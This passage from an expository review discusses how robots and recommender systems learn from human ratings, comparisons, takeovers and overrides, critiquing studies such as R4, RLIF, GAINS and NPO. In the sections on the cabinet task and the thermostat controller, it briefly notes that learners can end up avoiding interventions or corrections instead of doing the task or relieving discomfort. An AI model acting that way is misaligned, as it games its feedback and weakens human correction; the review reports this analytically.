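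In an appendix, Kharyal and colleagues show that when ratings are noisy, the loss for a given clip is lowest when its rank equals the average rating it would receive. The order therefore comes out right as long as better clips get better ratings on average, even if many single ratings are wrong. The analysis leaves out the randomness in drawing the clips. Accidental slips should do little harm if there are enough ratings of similar handovers for them to average out. Fatigue is more dangerous because it can put the averages themselves in the wrong order, and more ratings will not fix that. This happens, for example, if a worker marks everything down after three in the afternoon and the slow handovers happen to come then.

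A simulation with a two-jointed pendulum supports the point about slips. The team moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class at random, and R4 with 80% of its ratings altered did about as well as the older method with 10% altered.

In the benchmark tests, a program generated the ratings from each task's built-in reward. With a fixed set of rated clips, R4 roughly halved the distance penalty of a simulated reaching arm (−19.9 against −39.1 for the older method) and learned significantly faster on two other tasks. Kharyal and colleagues then compared R4 with four rivals on six walking, running and standing tasks, collecting feedback as the robots learned. R4 reached a significantly higher final score than all four rivals on four of the tasks. On the task of making a simulated humanoid stand, R4 averaged 537 and no rival averaged more than 31. They also write that R4 learned significantly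 faster than every rival on three tasks, but their own statistical tests support this only for the humanoid. Three of the rivals learned from comparisons between two clips. They received as many comparisons as R4 received ratings, so their simulated judges saw twice as many clips.

In the human study, eight people rated clips of the reaching arm, a one-legged hopping robot or both. The researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings from each person for each robot they rated. The arm's average score was −27.7 with R4 and −44.6 with the older method, and the hopper's was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older method. Both differences are statistically significant. In a workload survey, which the first three participants did not take, the average overall workload was 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey covered only ratings, so it can't show that they are easier than comparisons.

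These scores come from the simulator's reward, and the participants had read instructions on what good and bad movement looks like. The study therefore shows that R4 can recover a known goal from noisy ratings, but it doesn't test whether R4 can learn personal preferences. Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar simulator scores. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign of preferences that the simulator's reward misses, but inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern.

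### Standards that move

When a robot is still learning to hand objects to a worker, its early attempts are poor. If the worker rates the best of these "good", no higher class is left for better attempts a month later. R4 needs only the order of the classes, so the classes can change during training. Participants in the human study chose their own scales, with between 4 and 12 classes, and could add a lower number if they saw something worse than anything before. In the benchmark runs, the program first divided poor attempts into narrow classes and later merged them. For one walking task, it went from 16 classes to 10 after the first 40 ratings.

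This fixes a scale that is too short, but it doesn't help when the meaning of a class drifts. A "good" from January and a stricter "good" from June are still in the same class unless someone changes the earlier rating. The scoring screen in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes such corrections easier. When a person scores a new clip from 0 to 10, the screen shows the most relevant clips scored earlier, and the person can correct old scores.

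The software then turns the scores into comparisons. A hundred scored clips make 4,950 pairs, and in each pair the clip with the higher score counts as preferred, with less certainty when the gap is smaller. The assumed probability that a clip scored 9 is preferred to one scored 2 is 0.99, and for a 7 over a 6 it is 0.94. That is high for a one-point difference that the same person might reverse the next day. Because all 4,950 pairs come from 100 judgements, one careless score distorts 99 of them.

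### Comparing one batch with the last

Comparisons have a better record than ratings with physical equipment, where the usual problem is to find good values for a handful of machine settings and each trial uses time and material. Bayesian optimisation is a standard way to do this with few trials. It builds a statistical model of how performance depends on the settings, picks the most promising settings to try next, and updates the model with the result. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that used the method on real hardware. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation needs a numerical score for each trial, but the preferential version needs only a person who can say which of two results is better.

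The model is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown quality f(x) of every possible setting x as a random quantity and assumes that settings close to each other give similar quality. A common choice for the covariance between two settings x and x′ is

s² × exp(−½ Σ (x_d − x′_d)² / ℓ_d²)

where the sum runs over the individual settings, such as temperature and speed. The length ℓ_d expresses how far one can turn a particular knob before the quality changes much. If a batch made at 140 °C was good, the model expects one at 142 °C to be good as well, and is much less sure about 115 °C.

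A comparison enters the model through a formula called the probit likelihood. Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, derive it from the assumption that a person perceives each quality with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The probability of preferring batch a to batch b is then

Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / (√2 × σ))

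where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the batches differ in quality by σ, the person picks the better one 76% of the time, and at 2σ 92% of the time. The shape is almost the same as that of the noisy-choice model with two options.

People often can't tell two batches apart, and forcing them to choose adds a coin-toss to the data. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, therefore let them answer "the same". The model assumes that a person gives this answer when the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold γ, which the software estimates from the answers. With D for the true difference between the new batch and the old one,

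P(new is better) = Φ((D − γ) / (√2 × σ))

P(old is better) = Φ((−D − γ) / (√2 × σ))

and "the same" takes the rest. If D, γ and σ are all 0.04, the person prefers the new batch half the time, says "the same" 42% of the time and prefers the old one 8% of the time. So "the same" is informative: it suggests that the two settings are about equally good, and the model can use that.

The last part is the rule for choosing the next trial. Erarslan and colleagues pick the settings for which the person's answer should reveal the most about f*, the highest quality that any settings can reach:

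expected information = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given f*)

The entropy H measures how unpredictable the answer is. The first term favours trials whose outcome is uncertain. The second subtracts uncertainty that would remain even if f* were known, such as when two batches are equally mediocre. The rule therefore avoids batches that the person could hardly tell from the last one and batches that are obviously better or worse.

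Erarslan and colleagues tested their method on seven mathematical functions with known peaks, using a simulated judge that treated 10% to 35% of random pairs as indistinguishable. Their method had the lowest average error on all seven. On one two-dimensional function, the learned model put 90% of random pairs in the right order, compared with 82% when the method's threshold was fixed at zero. An existing method did better when every comparison had a clear winner, but theirs did better once about a tenth of the pairs were too close to call.

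### Three operators and an extruder

The team then tried the method on a laboratory extruder that makes a plant-based meat substitute. Two screws push a mixture of pea and hemp protein through a heated barrel to give it a fibrous texture. Finding the right settings for a new mixture can take a working day, and the result depends heavily on the operator's experience. No instrument measures the combination of fibre length, toughness and tearing force that the operator wants.

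Three operators took part, ranging from a novice on this machine to an expert. Each looked for the best combination of barrel temperature (110 to 160 °C), water feed (250 to 450 millilitres an hour) and screw speed (200 to 900 revolutions a minute). Changes in settings needed five to ten minutes to take effect, and judging the product took about as long. Samples change as they cool, so operators compared each one only with the sample before it.

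A fourth operator had made the first 15 samples, with settings spread evenly over the permitted range. The team froze them, reheated pieces for each of the three operators and recorded their comparisons. Each operator then made 15 more samples with settings chosen by the software and judged each one immediately. For two of these, including the last, the software chose the settings it estimated to be best rather than the most informative ones.

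Operators stopped a run if they expected the recommended settings to block the extruder or if the product was clearly flawed, and the new sample then counted as not preferred. This is a sensible way to keep the search moving, but it loses information because a near-blockage and a sample that was a little too tough are recorded as the same answer. *Preference-based MPC calibration* by Zhu, Bemporad and Piga (2020), which tunes controllers by comparison in simulation, suggests a refinement for cases where both runs had to stop: the person can prefer the one that lasted longer. Neither approach replaces fixed limits on the settings, and the extruder team chose its temperature range beforehand to avoid a high risk of blockage.

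All three operators were satisfied with the final product and judged it good enough for the next stage of development, which involves instrument tests and a tasting panel. Each then tried one to four times to beat it using any method, and none preferred their own result. They had each answered "the same" two to four times, and the estimated thresholds were similar, at 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05.

This result is encouraging for someone who runs such a machine, especially because the method worked for a novice. But the demonstration was small and had no control group. Nobody searched for the settings by hand for a full day, or with a different algorithm, so we don't know how much time the method saved. The operators who judged the final product had also spent hours guiding the search towards it. Erarslan and colleagues are clear that they have shown the method is feasible, not that it is better than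 the alternatives.

The three operators' searches ended at different settings. One operator's was moderate in temperature and water, another found two separate regions acceptable, and the third strongly favoured a high water content. Erarslan and colleagues attribute this to taste. They may be right, but 30 samples are not many for a search over three parameters, and no operator repeated the procedure. If the same person had reached a different result on a second attempt, the differences between operators would be weak evidence of differences in taste. A manufacturer would want to check that the results are repeatable before giving each shift its own recipe.

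### Painting with a robot, and trusting one

*Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Painting Combining Preference-Based Optimization and Dynamic Motion Primitives* (Cella, Ristic and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to tune a robot that holds a curved workpiece of about one square metre while a person spray-paints it. The robot tilts the piece to follow the painter's hand. Three numbers set the overall pace, how quickly the robot responds when the hand turns, and how much it magnifies the turn. Fifteen students tested it with food colouring instead of paint. After each new run, they said whether it was better than, worse than or as good as the best one so far.

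The software was GLISp, the same algorithm that Zhu and colleagues used. It uses a sum of smooth bumps, centred on the settings already tried, in place of the Gaussian process. It chooses the heights of the bumps so that preferred settings score better by a small margin, but allows some violations because people contradict themselves. It picks each new trial by balancing a good predicted score with distance from earlier trials. Each student did 15 runs, and the first six provided the model's initial data.

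The students settled on different paces, with runs lasting from about 14 to 50 seconds. Students of similar height tended to end up with similar settings, which suggests that the comparisons reflected real differences in reach and posture. In one early run, the algorithm specified joint speeds that the robot could not reach.

Cella and colleagues compared the tuned robot with one that held the piece still. The up-and-down spread of the painter's hand fell by 31% on average, although it rose for two of the 15. They report that the side-to-side spread fell by 29% to 73%, but much of that may come from how they calculated it. They split the hand positions into two groups for the tuned robot and measured the spread within each, but measured the spread of all positions together for the still robot. If a painter's hand covers a width evenly, splitting the data this way halves the measured spread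 even if the movement is unchanged. Any moving robot should also spare the painter some reaching, so the team would have needed to test a moving robot with standard settings to find out what the comparisons contributed.

Researchers have also used preference-based tuning for robotic sealing and object handling, and Cella and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Campagna and colleagues that used it to promote operators' trust in an industrial robot. Trust needs more care as a target than comfort, because an operator's preference between two runs shows which felt more trustworthy, not whether the robot is reliable. An arm that moves slowly and smoothly can feel dependable without failing any less often. A plant that tunes for trust should also monitor the failure rate, because operators who trust an unreliable machine are worse off than those who watch it.

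### What one answer is worth

A rating can carry more information than a comparison. A choice between two options gives at most one bit, or 1.6 bits if "the same" is allowed, while a rating on a five-class scale gives up to 2.3. Answers reach these limits only if they are all equally likely and free of error. On a line where 90% of handovers are acceptable, 5% bad and 5% good, a three-class rating yields only about 0.6 bits on average, because most of the answers are predictable. White and colleagues name such uneven classes as a weakness of their method, and the people in the R4 study also used their classes very unevenly. In such cases, a well-chosen comparison between two handovers of similar quality can provide more information than a rating.

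Learning from comparisons still takes a lot of work if each one requires a physical trial. Theiner and colleagues point out that a comparison provides much less information than a measured score, and they add easily obtained numerical data from a simulation or an approximate performance measure. This considerably reduced the number of experiments that needed a person when they tuned the trajectory planner of an automated car. A hand-designed proxy that is roughly right can thus be used to rule out the hopeless settings, and people can decide among the rest.

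Ratings and comparisons also require workers to remember different things. To rate consistently, a worker has to remember the same standard for weeks. The extruder operators had to remember only the previous sample, while the painters had to remember their best run so far, which could have been half an hour old by the end of an hour-long session. Comparing each result with the previous one requires less memory, but it doesn't always compare a new result directly with the best.

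Unlike comparisons, ratings let a person call both handovers bad. The learning methods make little use of this absolute judgement. R4 uses only the order of the classes, so it would learn the same reward if "bad, acceptable, good" became "terrible, bad, acceptable". White and colleagues' rescaling gives the clip with the highest predicted return a value of 1 even if the person disliked every clip. The absolute judgement is therefore most useful to the engineer who decides whether the robot is ready for the line. With comparisons, someone has to ask for that judgement separately, as the extruder team did when it asked each operator at the end whether the product was good enough.

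## Takeovers, stops and rejected recommendations

An operator who grabs a robot's arm or presses the stop button gives an unprompted, absolute judgement that the robot's behaviour was not good enough. If the operator then steers the arm for a few seconds, the software also gets a demonstration of something better. It can copy the demonstration, learn from the decision to intervene, or do both. The choice affects whether the robot can ever become better than the operator.

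### Copying the correction

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, trains a policy to reproduce a person's recorded actions. Small errors take the robot into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger errors. DAgger, a method from 2011, lets the robot act and asks a person what they would have done in each state it reached. This is tiring, and people's answers get worse when they can't feel how the machine responds. A later variant, HG-DAgger, lets the person take over at will and copies only what they do while in control.

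Such corrections show how to recover from a dangerous situation but not how to avoid one. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid getting that close. Similarly, if a worker shoves away a robot arm that arrives at face height, a robot that copies the shove will still arrive at face height before moving away.

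Copying also limits the robot to the operator's skill. Someone steering a seven-jointed arm with a 3D mouse may know exactly what the arm should do but still move it clumsily.

### Learning from the time before a takeover

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed a method called Expert Intervention Learning, which treats not intervening as evidence too. It assumes that the operator considers certain actions good enough in certain situations, leaves the robot alone while it keeps to them, and takes over as soon as it doesn't. The software sorts each recording accordingly:

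- The robot's steps up to shortly before the takeover are good enough, because the operator let them pass.
- The robot's last few steps before the takeover are bad.
- The operator's own steps are actions to copy.

It then learns a cost C for every action in every state, and the robot takes the action with the lowest cost. Good-enough steps should cost no more than a threshold B, bad steps should cost more than B, and the operator's action should cost less than the alternatives. Each violation adds to the loss:

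good-enough step: max(0, C − B)

bad step: max(0, B − C)

operator's step: Σ max(0, C(operator's action) − C(other action))

With B = 0, a good-enough step adds 0.4 to the loss if the model scores it at 0.4, and nothing if the model scores it at −0.4. A constant λ sets the weight of the copying term relative to the other two terms.

The method never adds these costs up over time, so it can't link a late takeover to an early mistake on its own. Instead, the designer has to decide how many steps before the takeover to mark as bad. In their experiments with a model car, Spencer and colleagues marked 15 steps, about three metres of driving, because the car's controller planned that far ahead.

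The method can also learn from emergency stops alone if the designer drops the copying term. This is consistent with Kaufmann and colleagues' view that stops are not sufficient for learning a reward, because stops can mark the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour but can't rank two acceptable handovers.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a fuller account of the method, proves that the policy will do nearly as well on these losses as the best policy the software can represent (Theorem 1 and its corollaries). By contrast, a policy that copies recoveries perfectly may be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require them.

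The experiment used a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. A human driver supervised the car and tried to intervene as consistently as possible.

| Method | Steps driven by the person before collisions stopped | Total steps | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | More than 1,680 | More than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
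| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as many steps as Expert Intervention Learning, so copying the person's actions was the faster way to learn to avoid collisions. But the car weaved because HG-DAgger had learned only from takeovers, which are jerky. Expert Intervention Learning also learned from long stretches of smooth driving in which the person did not intervene. In simulation, it needed the least data of all the methods on both a corner and a straight hallway. The real-car results come from one driver and one corner.

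Learning also depends on when the operator intervenes and how consistently. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how bad a car's driving had to be before a program took over. A program that intervened at the slightest fault did most of the driving and kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, but the car learned almost nothing from a very tolerant one. They also tried an inconsistent supervisor, a neural network that gave very different scores to similar-looking frames of a racing game. With this supervisor, Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both improved quickly at first and then stopped improving.

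The greatest risk in a factory is probably the assumption that silence means approval. A worker with both hands inside a housing can't stop the arm, and one who has given up on it may not bother. The software would record both as content with the robot. (This is one form of selective feedback.)

### Penalising the action before a takeover

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) needs no such labels for the steps before a takeover. Luo and colleagues give a reward of −1 to the action immediately before the operator takes over and 0 to everything else. For an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the best policy is then the one that provokes the fewest takeovers. Because later rewards count for less, the penalty shrinks gradually for actions further before the takeover. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an action certain to cause a takeover five steps later has a value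 of −0.9⁵, or about −0.59.

The algorithm trains on the operator's corrections but doesn't have to imitate them, so the robot can become better than the operator. Luo and colleagues assume that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. In their model, the operator judges how good each action is, and this judgment may be better than their control of the robot. If the operator thinks their own action would be better than the robot's by more than a tolerance δ, they take over with a fixed probability above one half (typically 0.95). Otherwise, they take over with one minus that probability.

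The analysis also assumes that neither the operator's own way of doing the task nor the policy behind their judgement would provoke more takeovers than necessary, and that training finds the best policy for the −1 reward. Under these assumptions (Theorem 6.3),

shortfall of RLIF ≤ min(shortfall of the operator's judgement, shortfall of the operator's control) + δε/(1 − γ)

A shortfall is how much less total task reward a policy earns than the best possible policy, and ε measures how often the learned policy departs from what the operator would do or would think best. The limit for DAgger contains only the shortfall of the operator's control.

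Suppose the best policy earns 10 points, the policy behind the operator's judgement would earn 9.5, and the operator earns 7 when steering. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the last term is 0.5. RLIF then falls short of the best policy by at most 1 point, and DAgger by at most 3.5. RLIF would suit an inspector who can spot a bad weld but can't weld. If the operator judges no better than they steer, the theorem shows no advantage for RLIF over DAgger.

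The theorem compares only the worst case of each method, so it supports a slightly weaker claim than Luo and colleagues' conclusion that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger under these assumptions. A method with a better worst case may still do worse on a particular task.

In their simulations, programs with different levels of skill played the operator. A score of 100 is that of a reference expert.

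| Task | Operator's own score | RLIF | RLIF with takeovers at random times | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking on two legs | About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping on one leg | About 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

A robot supervised by a very poor walker learned to walk as well as the reference expert. However, the simulated operators suited the theorem, because even the clumsy ones used a separate estimate of how well the robot was doing to decide when to intervene. Making that estimate less accurate worsened the results. Randomly timed takeovers also usually gave much worse results, which confirms that the timing carries information. But the hopping robot still averaged 75 with random takeovers from the weakest operator, so timing can't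 explain all of its success.

The team then let a person supervise a real arm. In six rounds, or about 20 minutes, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, and it succeeded every time. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with a 95% success rate. Neither task had a reward for success. These are good results for such a crude signal, and engineers would struggle to write a reward for unfolding cloth.

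### How consistent the timing is

RLIF penalises one particular action, so it matters whether the operator would take over at the same moment each time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GAINS* with 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched every video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both, more than half of the times differed by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames a second. The second operator was less consistent, with 39% of the times differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 (over 3.3 seconds).

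A penalty that comes three seconds late may fall on a harmless movement. The operators were watching recordings, though, and might have reacted faster to a real robot about to break something. But they had already seen each failure up to four times, which should have made their answers more alike than they would be on a production line.

GAINS, the method that Zhang and colleagues built in response, uses these rewards:

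- +10 for completing the task
- −1 for the step just before a takeover, or for a safety violation
- 0 for all other steps in simulation, and −0.05 on real robots to encourage speed

GAINS estimates the distribution of returns for each action, whereas most reinforcement learning methods estimate the average. Two networks each predict 25 quantiles, which are levels that the return will stay below with a given probability. During training, the software discards the highest predictions to counter overestimation. To act, the robot draws several candidate actions from its policy and compares them using only the lower part of each action's distribution, such as the lower half.

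Suppose sliding a box slowly always returns 4, while pushing it fast returns 10 half the time and −1 the other half, because the operator sometimes takes over. The fast push has the higher average return, 4.5 against 4. But the robot chooses by the average over the lower half of the distribution, which is −1 for the fast push and 4 for the slow slide, so it slides the box.

To make the comparison fair, Zhang and colleagues also gave RLIF the rewards for success and the penalties for safety violations. In simulation, people decided when to intervene and trained policies supplied the corrections. GAINS completed a box-arranging task 94% of the time, which they report as 44% better than RLIF, and was also clearly ahead at straightening a rope. Across tasks, they report a success rate 22% above RLIF's. On two easier tasks, picking up a cube and opening a cabinet, a method that relies more on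 copying did about as well as GAINS and learned faster than the other rival methods, probably because the corrections were reliable. When the team disturbed the trained robots mid-task, GAINS recovered 80.3% of the time on average, 43% better than HIL-SERL, a training system that uses corrections but doesn't penalise takeovers.

Two real robot arms learned to pick up a spoon and to plug in a USB stick. GAINS reached a success rate above 90% on both tasks within 35 to 60 minutes, and completed them faster than the people who had demonstrated them. RLIF did poorly with the USB stick. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to late or mistaken takeovers, because the operator's view was partly blocked. The success rates cover only the latest ten attempts in each run, averaged over three runs.

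These results show that GAINS works with human timing. They don't show that inconsistent timing was the other methods' main problem, because no experiment varied how consistent the timing was. When the team removed parts of GAINS on the box task, removing cautious action choice lowered the success rate by 13.4% and led to safety violations. Replacing the distribution with an average also lowered the success rate. But the largest reported drop, 30.7%, came from removing a change that helps the networks learn faster from the +10 reward for success and has little to do with takeovers. Every method received the same corrections on the box and rope tasks, but these may have suited GAINS best because the policies that supplied them had learned with GAINS.

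Zhang and colleagues also ran RLIF on the cabinet task in its original form, without a reward for success. For about 3,000 training steps it performed roughly as well as the version with that reward, and then it quickly got worse. They explain that it was learning mainly to avoid takeovers and had nothing to guide it towards opening the door. People have little reason to intervene when an arm stays in front of the cabinet and does no harm.

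The peg and cloth experiments seem to show the opposite, but they were short, and the operator may have taken over whenever the arm was slow. In RLIF's simulations, the operator program took over from a slow arm automatically, because it compared the robot's action with its own. The cabinet test allowed at most five takeovers per attempt, so a robot that had used them up could do anything without further penalty, which may have made the decline worse. One task is not much evidence, but the remedy is easy to apply, because a plant can usually detect whether a part is in place and reward that directly.

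### Rejected advice in a data-centre network

A system that only recommends actions gets its feedback after the operator has had time to think, and a rejection seldom depends on reaction speed. NPO is one such system. It advises engineers who run data-centre networks, for example on whether to take a faulty link out of service. Gaikwad and Doke (2025), in *NPO*, describe how it learns from four responses, each of which has a numerical label y:

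| Response | Label y |
|---|---|
| Like: the engineer accepts or endorses the recommendation | 1 |
| Neutral | 0.5 |
| Skipped: no judgement | Between 0.2 and 0.4 |
| Override: the engineer rejects it | 0 |

Each type of situation has a score R between 0 and 1 for the recommended action. After each response, the software moves the score part of the way towards the label:

R ← R + η(y − R)

The learning rate η sets the size of each update. NPO shows a recommendation only if it scores above a threshold and passes separate guardrails, such as a ban on removing links that have little backup.

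If a recommendation has R = 0.80, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.7, one override lowers its score to 0.80 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.80) = 0.72, and the engineers still see it. A second override lowers the score to 0.648, and the recommendation disappears.

Three skipped recommendations can have the same effect. If the label for skipping is 0.3, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.75, then to 0.705 and 0.665. The first neutral response would have lowered it only to 0.77. An engineer who is too busy to answer therefore lowers a recommendation's score more than one who reads it and has no opinion. This is probably unintended, because Gaikwad and Doke also define a loss that penalizes skipping less than a neutral response.

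NPO also changes the threshold, choosing among 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 by Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance using the option that has worked best so far with trying others. The software counts the likes and overrides that followed each threshold. For each threshold, it draws a random success rate that is plausible given those counts, then uses the threshold with the highest draw. Suppose 0.7 has 18 likes and 2 overrides, and 0.9 has a single like. In a common version of the method, draws for 0.7 cluster around 0.86, while draws for 0.9 can range from about 0.2 to nearly 1, so the software mostly uses 0.7 but sometimes tries 0.9.

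These counts don't measure the harm of withholding good advice. A high threshold that shows engineers only the most obvious repairs may receive only likes. If the software happens to choose a threshold of 0.5 or 0.6, the recommendation with a score of 0.648 is shown again. Otherwise, nobody can see or like it, so its score doesn't change.

### What NPO's results show

Gaikwad and Doke report that operations teams use NPO in production. Over 12 months, engineers overrode 16 recommendations, less than 1% of the total. The average time to repair performance problems fell by 33%, and diagnosis took half as long.

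These results are useful for a working system, but they provide little evidence about learning from overrides. Sixteen overrides, spread over many types of situation, can't have changed many scores, although each also triggered a controlled retraining. The recommendations come from playbooks that engineers wrote and reviewed, and this alone could explain why engineers rarely reject them. Gaikwad and Doke don't compare the live system with a version that ignores feedback.

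They compare NPO with and without learning from overrides in simulation, which is also the source of all their learning curves. A program with built-in preferences played the engineer. It was more likely to override a recommendation when NPO's score was far from the program's own score, and more likely to like one when the two were close. The loss fell steadily when NPO learned from overrides and stagnated when it didn't. This shows that the software works as designed. But the simulated engineer overrode advice only because the score was wrong, so correcting the score was bound to help.

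The theory behind the curves contains a mistake. Gaikwad and Doke state that R approaches the average label and that the loss, |y − R|, approaches zero (Theorem I). Both can be true only if the engineers always respond in the same way. Suppose they like a recommendation 80% of the time and override it 20% of the time, so the average label is 0.8. At R = 0.8, the loss is 0.2 after each like and 0.8 after each override, which averages

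0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The loss is lowest at R = 1, where it still averages 0.2. A second theorem, about whether the system retrains at the right moments, has the same problem because it assumes that the loss reaches zero.

With a fixed learning rate, the score doesn't settle at the average either, but keeps moving around it. At η = 0.1 and an average of 0.8, it typically strays by about 0.09 in either direction if the responses are independent. Two overrides in a row, which will happen sooner or later, are enough to take the score from 0.8 to below a threshold of 0.7, so advice that engineers like four times out of five can disappear by chance.

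Mixed feedback may also mean that one score covers two situations. If engineers accept the removal of a link at night and reject it during the day, the average score fits neither case. Separate scores by time of day would be near 1 at night and near 0 during the day, and the loss could then approach zero. A loss that stays high is therefore a reason to look for a fact missing from the description of the situation, as with the missing features in a reward model.

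### Thermostat overrides

People override thermostats without thinking of it as feedback. Liang, Say and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, designed a controller that learns from this when to run a building's heating or cooling. Every 15 minutes it turns the equipment on or off, and its reward is

−(w × discomfort + (1 − w) × electricity cost)

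where w is the weight on comfort. The controller doesn't know which temperature the occupants want. It estimates their discomfort from the overrides in the past four hours, and recent ones count for more. An override 15 minutes after an earlier one costs 1.65 points, and one that comes two hours after it costs 1.07. If people are at home and leave the controls alone, the controller receives a small bonus.

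In the formula as Liang and colleagues write it, the sum includes only earlier overrides, so the first override after four hours without one forfeits the bonus but adds no other penalty. The formula therefore strongly discourages repeated overrides but barely discourages the first.

The occupants in this study were simulated. The weather, the electricity prices and the times when people were at home came from real records, but a formula produced the overrides:

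probability of an override = ((indoor temperature − 22 °C) / 3)²

with an upper limit that the researchers could set. At 23.5 °C the probability is 0.25, and at 25 °C it reaches 1. An override happens only if someone is at home and the controller is doing the opposite of what would bring the room towards 22 °C. Simulated occupants therefore never turn up the heating because they have just come in from the cold, and never argue with each other about the setting.

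Even with such clear feedback, the learning controller left the room outside 19 to 25 °C for 10.2% of the time that people were at home, compared with 3.1% for a simple rule that held 22 °C whenever anyone was in. The controller had to learn the preferred temperature, which the rule was given, and its 10.2% is an average over all settings of w, including those that put cost first. Still, the figures don't support the claim that it maintained or improved comfort compared with the rule. It did lower energy costs by responding to electricity prices.

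Liang and colleagues then tested what happens when people complain less. They lowered the upper limit on the probability of an override from 1 to 0.5, so that even very uncomfortable occupants reacted only half the time. The room stayed about as far from 22 °C as before in most versions of the controller, but the total cost fell slightly because there were fewer overrides to count as discomfort. A building manager who reads only that score would conclude that the service had improved. (Scores like this also give a controller an incentive to avoid corrections rather than discomfort.)

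### What an override can mean

In these systems an override lowers the value of whatever the person rejected. But people reject good advice too. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, cite a review in which doctors and nurses overrode between 46% and 96% of computer alerts about medication, depending on the study. They argue that each override is evidence, but not always evidence about the recommendation. Singh and colleagues, who work at the clinical AI company Altitude, sort overrides into five types. Moved from the clinic to a maintenance workshop, these would be:

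| Reason for the override | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Private knowledge | The technician knows that the spare part is out of stock | The facts that the system records |
| Disagreement | With the same facts, an experienced technician thinks the bearing will last | The reward model |
| Lack of time or tools | The technician agrees, but the shift ends in ten minutes | Nothing; leave the override out of the training data |
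| Site rules | A supervisor must approve the repair first | The system's description of local rules |
| Missing skill | The technician has never done this repair and calls a contractor | The estimate of the technician's skill, and perhaps their training |

NPO's update treats all five rows as disagreement. When the reason is missing skill, the system can learn that good advice is bad. Suppose a repair is right but difficult, and 35 of 50 technicians reject it because they don't trust themselves to do it. The software stops recommending it, although the 15 technicians who can judge it all agree with it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

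Their remedy is to make the rationality parameter depend on skill:

β = β₀ + β₁ × skill

Whether the software keeps the recommendation depends on β₀, a constant that somebody has to choose. In an invented example, the 35 technicians who rejected the recommendation have a skill of 0.2, the 15 who accepted it have a skill of 1, and each response counts in proportion to its β. With β₀ = 0.1 and β₁ = 1, the rejections weigh 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 and the acceptances 15 × 1.1 = 16.5, so the software keeps the recommendation. With β₀ = 0.5 and the same β₁, the totals are 24.5 and 22.5, so the software drops it.

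It also depends on knowing who is skilled. Singh and colleagues estimate skill from how well the current reward model predicts a person's choices, use those estimates to improve the model, and repeat. An expert who often disagrees with the system for good reasons may therefore look incompetent, and their objections will count for less. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and propose to check the result against what later happened to patients. A plant could similarly check whether machines failed after technicians rejected a repair, but technicians may reject repairs mainly on machines in good condition, which could skew the comparison. The proposal comes from work on a live system, but its figures are illustrative and the team has not yet reported a validation.

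Distrust and habit don't fit neatly into the table. *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems* (Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos, 2024) lists several reasons why people depart from advice, including confidence in their own judgement, aversion to algorithms, different goals and different readings of the same situation. The paper proposes that the system estimate the person's state of mind from past responses and use this estimate when choosing what to recommend. Its mathematics assumes that the person never has information the system lacks, which rules out the missing spare part. A system built on this assumption could mistake a well-informed technician for a distrustful one.

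Someone who accepts or rejects every recommendation reveals nothing about any single one. Singh and colleagues describe a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without examining them, and consider these acceptances almost worthless as evidence. NPO's engineers reject less than 1% of its advice, but the override rate alone doesn't show whether the advice is excellent or the engineers have stopped reading it.

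A replacement value is more informative than a plain rejection because it shows how far the technician's choice is from the recommendation. If the system recommends tightening a bolt to 40 newton-metres and the technician chooses 42, the recommendation was nearly right and the correct value is probably a little higher. If the technician chooses 70, either the system or the technician probably lacks relevant information.

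Singh and colleagues also recommend occasionally showing advice the system has learned to withhold, and keeping track of what it no longer recommends. For NPO, this would give the recommendation stuck at 0.648 a chance to be recommended again. It is harder to find out why someone rejected a recommendation. Singh and colleagues try to infer the reasons from patterns in thousands of responses. NPO's engineers can record an explanation with each override, and at 16 a year, someone could read them all.

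## Workers' own task actions and interface logs

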